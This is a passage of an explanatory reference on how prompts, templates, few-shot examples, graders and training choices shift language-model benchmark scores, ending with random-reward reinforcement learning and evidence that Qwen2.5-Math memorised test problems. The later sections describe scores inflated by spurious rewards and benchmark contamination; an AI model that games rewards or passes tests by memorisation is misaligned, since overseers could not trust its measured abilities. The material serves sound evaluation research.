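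Stronger base models, by contrast, score higher with lettered options than with full answer texts. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. With full answer texts, Llama-2-13B scored 59.4 and Llama-3-8B scored 60.2. With lettered options and the same number of solved examples, they scored 67.6 and 78.6. The gap between the models was 0.8 points in the first format and 11 points in the second. Full-text scoring can help measure a weak model that cannot use lettered options, but it can also hide how much better a strong model is.

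Instruction-tuned models don't always do best with listed options, although evaluators often assume they do. Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) tested this with *FIN-bench-v2*, a set of Finnish benchmarks, on four tuned models with between 27 billion and about 110 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.57 with full answer texts and 0.70 with listed options. On a test of analogies, however, Poro 34B Chat dropped from 0.87 with full answer texts to 0.53 with listed options.

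The sharpest contrast came on GoldenSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. Without solved examples, all four models scored above 0.60 when scored on full answer texts, but close to chance when choosing from listed options. With one solved example, three of them matched or beat their full-text scores when choosing from listed options, while Poro 34B Chat stayed near chance. The three that improved clearly had the ability the test was meant to measure, but had failed to use the format without an example. The task may explain part of the contrast, because full-text scoring directly measures the choice of a continuation, and a list of labelled continuations is an unusual way to ask for one.

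### Asking a model for a judgement

Evaluators can also ask a model about language instead of looking at its probabilities. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared the two approaches in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. For example, a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". An evaluator can read those probabilities directly, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities in both cases.

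Hu and Levy ran four kinds of test on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "The archer released the interview"), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. For each test, they read the model's probabilities directly and also tried three ways of asking the model for its answer.

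Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as asking the model. The more a question differed from plain next-word prediction, the less its results correlated with the direct measurement. Models that performed above chance did better when they saw both sentences together than when they judged each one alone.

A wrong answer to such a question therefore does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Yet researchers had drawn large conclusions from such questions. Hu and Levy cite a study that asked GPT-3 to judge grammar and concluded that the model lacked understanding of even common words.

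Hu and Levy tested models that are now old and gave them no solved examples. They also had to leave out chat models because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for them, so the size of the gap in a current assistant is unknown. Direct measurement also depends on scoring choices. On BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that Hu and Levy used, lm-eval conventionally compares raw totals. *TokEval* notes that this means comparing sentences with unequal numbers of tokens.

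### How much sensitivity comes from the grader

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the grading. They tested seven instruction-tuned models: four open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o wrote 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, except that the three multiple-choice benchmarks shared one set, which varied the instruction, the labels and the requested form of reply.

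The researchers first used conventional grading methods. On multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the options. For NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, they measured word overlap with the correct answer. For MATH, a set of competition problems, a program extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one.

They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and used it to judge whether the reply matched the correct answer. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no conventional grader, so they used only the Gemini judge.

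On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under conventional grading, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge graded the answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, which is impossible with so small a deviation and is probably a misprint.) The models' rankings were also more consistent across templates under the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, for the same models in both columns.

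| Benchmark | Conventional grader | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

When all seven models are included, the judge's correlations on the three multiple-choice benchmarks rise to between 0.90 and 0.95. Conventional grading covered only the four open models, so it has no equivalent figures. On ARC-Challenge, the three commercial models all scored well above the open ones, and models that far apart are easy to rank consistently.

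The templates may explain why conventional grading did so badly. One of them specifies a reply in the form "I have chosen option", followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction will make "I" the most probable next token, so a grader that compares the probabilities of the letters at that point is comparing tokens the model is unlikely to produce there. This would also explain why Sclar and colleagues found *less* sensitivity when they compared the probabilities of valid options, since their prompts contained solved examples that showed the model where the answer belonged.

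The same effect appeared in older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.56. Hua and colleagues conclude that the variability always came from the grading, and that newer models have not fixed anything.

The judge's high, steady scores did not come from accepting nearly every reply. Gemma-2 averaged 0.90 under the judge, the same as with its best template under conventional grading, and a lenient judge would probably have scored it higher. Three students also marked 600 replies for each benchmark, and the judge agreed closely with their majority verdict. Cohen's kappa was 0.92 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was weaker on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students agreed with each other only about as well there.

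The judge is designed to ignore the format of a reply, so its scores don't show whether a model followed the requested format. That is appropriate for measuring what a model knows. But if another program has to read the reply, a model that doesn't follow the format has failed at part of the task.

The students' marks also show more sensitivity to the template on individual questions than the averages do. For 86 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions, Gemma-2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this was true of only 52 percent, so the choice of template could change whether the model was right on nearly half of the questions. Neither sampling nor a rigid grader can explain these changes, because the researchers used greedy decoding and people marked the answers. Hua and colleagues nevertheless take these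 rates as evidence that templates have minimal effect.

The argument is also limited to tasks with a short correct answer for the judge to consult, which excludes programming, long written answers and agent tasks. The multiple-choice templates kept the options in the same order and did not reword the question, so the study did not measure position bias. *ReliableEval* (2025) resampled prompts for five leading models of the time and still found substantial sensitivity in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

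The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two models choose the better of two responses, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. The sample is tiny, and choosing between responses leaves more room for doubt than checking a reply against a correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got almost identical results when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

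The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's. Poor grading caused most of the swings in average accuracy on these multiple-choice tests, but a model's answers to individual questions still changed with the prompt.

### Two graders for the same mathematics answers

On MATH, rule-based grading was as consistent across templates as the judge. But a consistent grader can still score a model too low if that model always writes its answers in a notation the grader rejects. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic graders on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It measured pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 sampled answers is correct. The table shows the instruction-tuned model's score minus the base model's.

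| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Instruction tuning appears to lower Qwen3-14B's score by more than 10 points under the standard grader, but by almost nothing under Math-Verify. For Kimi-K2, the sign of the difference between the two versions changes with the grader, but 0.4 points is only two problems out of 500, so neither grader shows a real difference.

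Math-Verify raised the score of the tuned Qwen3-14B from 78.0 to 84.4 but lowered the base version's from 88.8 to 85.2. For Kimi-K2, it lowered both versions' scores by about 5 points. The effect of a grader, like that of a prompt, can therefore depend on the model version, so adding a fixed correction to every score would not correct the comparison.

Munjal and colleagues checked examples by hand and found mistakes by both graders. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction. Both graders rejected the answer "C" because the answer key had the letter in brackets. Nobody marked all the answers by hand, so the smaller gap is not necessarily the true one.

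The two versions' answers also reached the graders in different ways. For base models, a small helper model copied out the first final answer it found. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, and software repaired faulty output where it could. A copying mistake by the helper or a reply that the software could not repair could therefore lower one version's score without affecting the other's.

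## Solved examples placed before the question

In the Finnish tests, one solved example raised three models' scores on GoldenSwag's listed options from near chance to at least the level of their full-text scores. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model works out how to handle a new case from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This makes capability harder to measure, because an example may reveal an ability the model already had or teach it something that lasts only as long as the example stays in the prompt.

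### What an example can supply

An evaluator might put this before the photosynthesis question:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer: B
```

A model can use this example to infer the task (answer the question rather than write another one), the format (a letter with no explanation) and the possible answers (A to D). The example doesn't show how to work out the answer, but a solved arithmetic problem that included its working would.

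Examples that show a model the task or the format mostly reveal an ability it already has. A solved question about Mercury doesn't help a model work out which gas plants take in, so a model that starts answering science questions well after seeing it must already have known the science. Examples also show the range of possible answers, which alone can raise a score from zero to chance, so a rise of that size isn't evidence of knowledge. A model that never replied with a valid letter would score zero, but once it had seen that the answer must be A, B, C or D, it could score about 25 percent by guessing.

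A solved example comes closest to teaching when it supplies a method. In base 9, for instance, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 16 = 44. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models struggled with this kind of sum. If a model succeeded only after a worked example showed it the carrying rule, that would show that it can apply a new rule, but not that it already knew base-9 arithmetic. Someone who wants to know what a user could get out of the model with a little effort may still count this as a success.

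Evaluators can test which parts of a solved example matter by removing them one at a time. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, did this with instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, using eight examples with written-out reasoning. They replaced the question in each example with "xxx", then the question and the reasoning, and finally everything, including the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each step. The closing phrase still helped when it was all that remained, although it contains no mathematics. Fully blanked examples were no better than no examples.

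The phrase helped because common evaluation programs took the last number in a reply as the answer. Without examples, the models often put their answer inside a typesetting command for a box, as the prompt had asked, and the programs misread some of these replies. When Cheng and colleagues made the grader read the number in the box, the zero-shot score rose above all the few-shot scores. This comparison was uneven because they had corrected only the zero-shot grading, but when they used the corrected grader throughout, examples still gave the stronger models no clear advantage.

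Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of classification tasks, which suggested that examples mainly show what the inputs and answers tend to look like.

### How examples bias the answer

Examples can also push a model towards a particular answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Calibrate Before Use*, using GPT-3, then a new base model. One of their main tests was SST-2, in which the model labels snippets of film reviews as positive or negative.

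GPT-3 favored whichever label was most common among the examples, a tendency called majority-label bias. When there was only one example, the model often repeated that example's label. On a test with 14 topics, the smallest version evaluated, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 36.0 percent with no examples and 25.9 percent with one.

GPT-3 was also biased toward labels near the end of the prompt. This recency bias could outweigh the majority label. After three positive reviews and then one negative, the model labeled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative. A third bias, toward words that are common in ordinary text, came from pretraining. On the topic test, the model predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two were equally frequent in the data.

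Because of recency bias, the order of the examples affects the score. The small GPT-3 scored 88.5 percent with two film reviews as examples and 51.3 percent, about chance, with the same two reviews in reverse order. With four examples, one set of SST-2 results ranged from 54.3 to 93.4 percent depending on the order.

Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all of them on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. With one order, the largest GPT-2 reached 88.7 percent accuracy, but the next size down reached only 51.6 percent. Across all 24 orders, the correlation between the scores of the smallest and largest GPT-3 models they tested was 0.05. In the earlier equation, most of the effect of order must therefore lie in the interaction between model and prompt, so an order that suits one model could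 easily put another at a disadvantage.

Larger models varied less on film reviews, but not on every task, and adding more examples did not reliably help. *Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of ordering examples with the effect of choosing them. It also reports that it is hard to find orders that work well everywhere.

Most of the bad orders that Lu and colleagues examined made the model give far too many inputs the same label. Such a model may still be able to tell good reviews from bad ones but have the cut-off between labels in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues found this with one prompt that made GPT-3 call too many reviews positive. When they raised the cut-off for a positive label from the usual probability of 0.50 to 0.68, accuracy reached 94 percent.

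Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates a better cut-off without any labelled data:

1. Build the prompt with its examples as usual, but put a content-free input such as "N/A" in place of the test question.
2. Record the probability of each label. Since the input contains no information, any preference is a bias.
3. For each real question, divide the probability of each label by the probability recorded in step 2.
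4. Choose the label with the largest result.

Suppose the content-free input gets a probability of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real review divided by content-free input | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The answer changes from positive to negative because adding the review lowers the model's probability for positive from 0.7 to 0.6. The logarithm of the divided score is a version of the mutual-information score from the previous section, with the examples included in both prompts.

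Calibration raised GPT-3's average accuracy by up to 30 points. In some cases, the small GPT-3 with calibration beat the full-size GPT-3 without it by up to 19.3 points, although the full-size model was more than 50 times larger. A comparison of two models could therefore rank the weaker one higher if only that model had a well-placed cut-off.

However, the method sometimes lowered scores that were already high, in one case from 97.9 to 95.5 percent. Accuracy also depended on the choice of content-free input. On SST-2 with one example, it was 66.5 percent without calibration, 69.1 percent with calibration on the word "the," and 79.4 percent with "the man." Lu and colleagues found that calibration improved scores but left a lot of variation between orders of the examples. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which the bias estimate was inaccurate for inputs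 of several sentences. It also describes alternatives that use random words from the task's own texts or a batch of real inputs.

Calibration also assumes that a neutral input should make every label equally likely, which is a poor assumption when one label is much more common than the others. Like log-probability scoring, it works only when the evaluator can see the model's probabilities.

### Nested grammar, with and without practice

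Biased examples can lower a score, but leaving out examples can also lead to a wrong conclusion, as it did in a dispute over whether language models can process nested sentences.

In "The keys that the man holds are old", one clause sits inside another. "Holds" must agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". Linguists care about such sentences because nesting can in principle go on indefinitely, and many regard this recursion as central to human language. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) concluded that an older type of network did not process nested sentences in a genuinely recursive way. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021) then tested four models built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*.

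The transformers were nearly perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together. When three words were added between them, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", accuracy fell below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The models were therefore making a systematic error, perhaps because the other nouns made them favour the plural verb. Lakretz and colleagues interpreted this as a shortcoming in recursive processing, and they contrast the models with people in their paper's title.

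The researcher Andrew Lampinen objected that the comparison was unequal because the human participants had received training on the task, while the models had seen no examples. When he gave the models a short preamble of examples, the conclusion reversed. According to the summary in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), transformers given a few examples can handle complex nested sentences as well as humans, and humans may also need some experience of the task before they do well on the hardest ones.

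*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* calls it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that every failed test shows a missing competence. Here, the models may have failed only because the prompt didn't make clear what kind of continuation the test required.

A few solved examples are far too little text to learn English agreement from, so the models must have relied on grammar they already knew. But the examples might have taught them a shortcut. In the sentence about the keys, the inner verb agrees with the second noun, and a model could learn to match the second noun without processing any nesting. People could learn the same shortcut during their training, so this possibility doesn't justify the original contrast between humans and models, but it does weaken the claim that either succeeded through recursion.

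Models may also use meaning as a shortcut. Given "the dog the cat chased", a model could guess which animal did the chasing from what dogs and cats usually do. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) therefore varies both the depth of nesting and the plausibility of the sentence, and points out that earlier tests had controlled one or neither. Lampinen's result shows that the original comparison could not support its conclusion, but a few examples and a matching score cannot show how the models succeed.

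### Are emergent abilities few-shot learning?

Solved examples are also central to a broader argument about what larger models can do. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Such jumps worry people who study AI safety, because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly.

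In 2024, a group led by Sheng Lu (not the Lu of the ordering study) proposed that many of these abilities are really in-context learning. The group tested models from four families on 22 tasks and tried to separate the effects of examples, instruction tuning and chain of thought. Berti and colleagues report that without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a grammar test that used nonsense words.

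Instruction-tuned models can solve many tasks with no examples in the prompt, which seemed to contradict the proposal. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), which supports the proposal, reports that these were largely the same tasks that models could solve through in-context learning. Sheng Lu's group inferred that tuning lets an instruction trigger the process that examples otherwise trigger.

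Bigoulaeva and colleagues, who had all worked on that study, tested the idea further by instruction-tuning 90 models and comparing each with its base model. On LLaMA-2-13B, the tuned model's scores without examples correlated significantly with the base model's scores with examples. The researchers also trained a version to write its own examples before answering, and gave those examples to the base model. On tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tests, the tuned models solved no task that the base models could not solve with examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuning extends what pretraining provides but does not create fundamentally new abilities.

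A correlation is weak support for that conclusion, because two models that work quite differently will still tend to do badly on the same tasks if some tasks are harder than others. The finding about what the tuned models could not solve is more direct evidence, but it comes from six BIG-bench tasks and models with at most 13 billion parameters. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have seen some test questions in pretraining.

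Berti and colleagues reply that the 2024 findings may no longer apply because later models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are so much better. These models' high scores show that a model can solve hard problems without examples in its prompt, but the proposal already allowed for that in tuned models, so the scores alone can't refute it. A stronger challenge is that these models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that Bigoulaeva and colleagues did not test.

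The proposal may also move the puzzle of emergence to in-context learning rather than solve it. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* explains emergence by saying that in-context learning improves with scale until it can solve a given task, which still leaves a model size below which the model fails and above which it succeeds. This matters for the safety argument, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues say their findings contradict the idea that such abilities pose an existential threat. But if a model can do something dangerous after reading three examples, a malicious user can supply them.

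Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues dispute whether the jumps are real, arguing that all-or-nothing grading creates them. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*⁴. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 6 to 24 to 66 percent. With partial credit for each digit, the improvement would look smooth.

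Berti and colleagues are not persuaded, partly because partial credit can reward bad arithmetic. An answer of 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, such as French–English translation, where scores still jumped under partial credit. They describe contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who analyzed thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. There is good evidence that some apparent emergence comes from examples or grading, but it does not show that all of it does.

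### Do newer models still need examples?

Cheng and colleagues found that solved examples mostly don't help strong tuned models on school and competition mathematics. They tried seven ways of choosing examples, from random selection to picking the most complex ones, and few-shot scores were usually equal to or below zero-shot scores. When examples did raise scores, the gain was often around 0.2 points. Examples written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better than ordinary ones but rarely beat zero-shot prompting. Replacing half of the examples' tokens with "XXX" made little difference in most settings, so the examples seem to have gone largely unused.

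Three weaker models, LLaMA-2-7B, Qwen-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, did improve substantially with examples even under the corrected grader, so the gain can't have come from format alone. The worked solutions probably supplied steps that these models struggled to produce themselves.

The result for strong models doesn't hold for every task. In one problem-solving test in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), GPT-4o scored 89.09 percent with examples and 5.45 percent without them. LLaMA-3.1-70B fell from 83.64 to 10.91 percent. Drops this large suggest that the examples contained information missing from the instructions, such as the exact form of a valid reply. Removing the examples generally affected reasoning models less, though they also lost accuracy on some tasks.

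*Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on images from materials science. Giving GPT-4o 16 examples raised its accuracy on one set of questions from 52.17 to 73.52 percent, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B did notably worse with examples. *TransMode-LLM* (2026), which predicts how people choose to travel, reports that examples helped in most cases. But it compared the zero-shot score with the best result from between one and ten examples. This favors the few-shot prompts, so the cases where they still scored lower are more informative than the cases where they scored higher.

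Examples can lower the scores of reasoning models too. In *Absurd World* (2026), which poses reasoning problems in altered versions of the real world, nearly all the models tested scored lower with examples. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from 2025, got a perfect score without examples and between 0.88 and 0.98 with them, depending on the invented world's rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 0.89 to 0.67 under one set of rules.

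Nobody has established why this happens. Cheng and colleagues noticed that one small model, Ministral-8B, seemed to copy the simplified reasoning in its examples. A reasoning model might likewise cut its thinking short. None of these measurements covers the leading models of 2026.

Examples may make a score steadier even when they don't raise it. In *DOVE*, Habba and colleagues compared prompts containing five random examples with prompts containing none. They found that accuracy consistently varied less across the study's other prompt changes when the prompt included examples, and they recommend adding examples where possible. But scores with examples still varied by more than 20 points on every dataset they plotted, and the examples made hardly any difference on a test of social common sense and a set of legal questions.

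Small models like those in *DOVE* are also the most likely to need help with the format. If an evaluator uses the same few examples throughout, the score may vary less with the punctuation, but it now depends on which examples she chose and their order.

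## Chat templates and system prompts

Solved examples can get a base model to answer a question instead of continuing it. The chat template does this for an instruction-tuned model. Evaluators rarely think of the template as part of the prompt's wording, but it can change a score more than most paraphrases do.

### What the markers do

The photosynthesis question is one line of raw text: "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?" To put it in a chat template, software adds the pieces below, in this order. The layout follows the Qwen models, and other model families use different markers for the same purposes.

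| Piece | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens a message, with the label "system" | Shows that standing instructions follow |
| The system prompt, such as a request to reason step by step | Sets how the model should answer |
| A marker that closes the message | Separates the instructions from the user's text |
| An opening marker with the label "user" | Shows that a request follows |
| The question | The only piece that comes from the benchmark |
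| A closing marker | Shows that the request is complete |
| An opening marker with the label "assistant", and nothing after it | Cues the model to write the reply |

The opening and closing markers are usually single tokens that the tokenizer reserves, so they rarely occur in ordinary text. During instruction tuning, the model sees many replies that begin right after the assistant label and end with a closing marker, so it learns to produce the closing marker itself. The software stops generating when that marker appears. Some templates insert a default system prompt if the evaluator doesn't supply one, so she may be testing the model with a system prompt she didn't choose.

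The prompt can fail to match the model in two ways. An evaluator may give a base model markers that were absent from its pretraining data. The weights that represent those tokens have had little or no training, and the model has not learned to associate them with answering. The model may also never produce the closing marker and keep generating new questions until it reaches the token limit. Conversely, an evaluator may give a tuned model the bare question, without the markers used in its training.

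Some templates consist mostly of ordinary words. One example is the R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model made from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. The template contains a description of a conversation between a user and an assistant, an instruction to put the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags, the question, and finally the tag that opens the reasoning. Because this reads like the start of a transcript, a base model has a better chance of continuing it sensibly.

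### Qwen2.5-Math with four prompts

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported the scores between 0.0 and 38.2 that appear at the start of this reference. They tested two base models for mathematics, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using four prompts. The first was the R1 template. The second was Qwen's own mathematics template, whose system prompt is an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The third put four solved examples before the question, and the fourth was the question alone.

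The researchers used greedy decoding with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The average covers five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| Prompt | 1.5B, average | 7B, average | 7B, MATH-500 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 | 69.0 |

(The paper prints 0.2 for the 7B model on AIME 2024 without a template, which must be a misprint for 20.0. AIME has 30 questions, so a single run can only score in steps of 3.3 points, and the average of 38.2 requires a figure of about 20.)

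With no template, the 7B model solved 69 percent of MATH-500. With the R1 template it solved none, a score that can't reflect its mathematical ability. Some of the loss may have come from the grading. The R1 template requires the answer to be inside tags, and a grader that checks for those tags would mark a correct solution wrong if it left them out.

The R1 template also reversed the order of the two models. The smaller model led by 7.9 points with this template but trailed by 2.3 to 5.1 points with the other prompts. This is an interaction in the sense of the earlier equation.

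The ranking of the prompts also changed with the benchmark. Four solved examples beat the Qwen template by 11 points on MATH-500 for the 7B model, but on AIME the Qwen template scored 16.7 and the examples 3.3, a difference of four questions. The Qwen template adds both markers and an instruction to the bare question, so the experiment can't show which of these lowered the score.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether other base models behave the same way. They gave six of them 500 questions from the MATH training set, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply attempted to answer the question, regardless of its quality. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template.

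These rates measure how often the models answered, so they don't show how much the R1 template helped Llama or DeepSeek answer correctly. They do show that no single template is neutral for every base model. The R1 template would put Qwen2.5-Math at a disadvantage, and a bare question would do the same to DeepSeek-V3-Base.

The reason Qwen2.5 does best with nothing around the question is uncertain. Its developers pretrained the mathematics models partly on question-and-answer pairs from chat data. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the developers joined each question directly to its answer, with no markers in between. A bare question would then look like the start of a training text, and the answer would be its natural continuation. If that is right, these "base" models have already had something close to supervised fine-tuning. Outsiders can't check the hypothesis because the training data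 are not public.

### What a mismatched template does to claims about training

Studies of reinforcement learning usually report scores before and after training. If the first score was measured with a template that the base model handles badly, training can raise the score simply by getting the model used to the template.

Let *B* be the base model's score with the template, *B\** its best score with any reasonable prompt, and *A* the trained model's score. The reported gain has two parts:

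A − B = (A − B\*) + (B\* − B)

The second part is recovery of format, which an evaluator could get by changing the prompt, without any training.

Oat-Zero-7B, which Liu and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the Qwen template, gives a rough idea of the sizes. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) later measured its MATH-500 score as 79.4. That is 28.8 points above the base model's score of 50.6 with the Qwen template. However, the base model scores 69.0 with no template, so 18.4 of those points are recovery of format and the other 10.4 are a gain over the base model's score without a template.

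This split is approximate because the scores come from two different test set-ups. It may also understate the trained model's ability, since that model might score higher with another prompt too. Still, Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that a mismatched template can destroy reasoning ability before reinforcement learning rebuilds it.

### Training on random rewards

A surprising result in 2025 drew attention to this problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the checking program with faulty or meaningless signals. In the most extreme version, they rewarded solutions at random.

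Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved anyway. The Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by one of the study's co-authors, gives these MATH-500 gains from the first release.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 24.6 |
| The model's own most common answer | 23.2 |
| An incorrect answer | 21.2 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 19.8 |
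| Nothing in particular (random) | 15.8 |

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* reports larger gains in its abstract than the earlier version did, at 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from true rewards. Other models, including OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, did not improve in this way.

A random reward favors no solution on average, so something else must explain the improvement. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO raises the probability of tokens in solutions that scored above the average for their problem and lowers it for tokens in solutions that scored below. Clipping keeps these changes small by no longer pushing a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set proportion.

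Suppose clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability to 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.02 can rise to 0.024 or fall to 0.016. A token with a probability of 0.90 can fall only to 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1. Clipping therefore stops some downward pushes on common tokens but no upward ones, so random pushes end up strengthening whatever the model already tends to do.

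In about 65 percent of its solutions, the base Qwen2.5-Math model wrote program code and predicted the output, since it had no way to run the code. After training with spurious rewards, the share was over 90 percent, and accuracy rose along with it. Interconnects reports that tests without clipping supported the explanation.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias without a language model, in a choice between two options with equal expected rewards. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, behaved as theory predicts, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start.

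The mechanism is plausible, but it may not explain the whole gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty rewards, cites a study that found the clipping bias too small to carry a signal. That study also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and it attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse.

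An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) separates the effect of the starting model from the effect of the solutions it writes. The researchers trained two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. The outcomes still differed, so the quality of the rewarded solutions can't be the only cause, and the random-reward effect isn't just a quirk of Qwen.

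*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the random-reward study by the same team, presents a "spurious" prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4 percent over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. If that figure means percentage points, as in the team's other results, changing the prompt improved the score about as much as training with random rewards did.

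### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain this differently in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposing that Qwen2.5 had already seen many of the test problems. They cut off each problem after 60 percent of its text and asked the model to continue. The table shows how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
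|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model reproduced the exact wording of about half the problems in MATH-500, which it could not have done by guessing, so it must have seen much of the test in training. It reproduced none of the problems in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which were released after the model.

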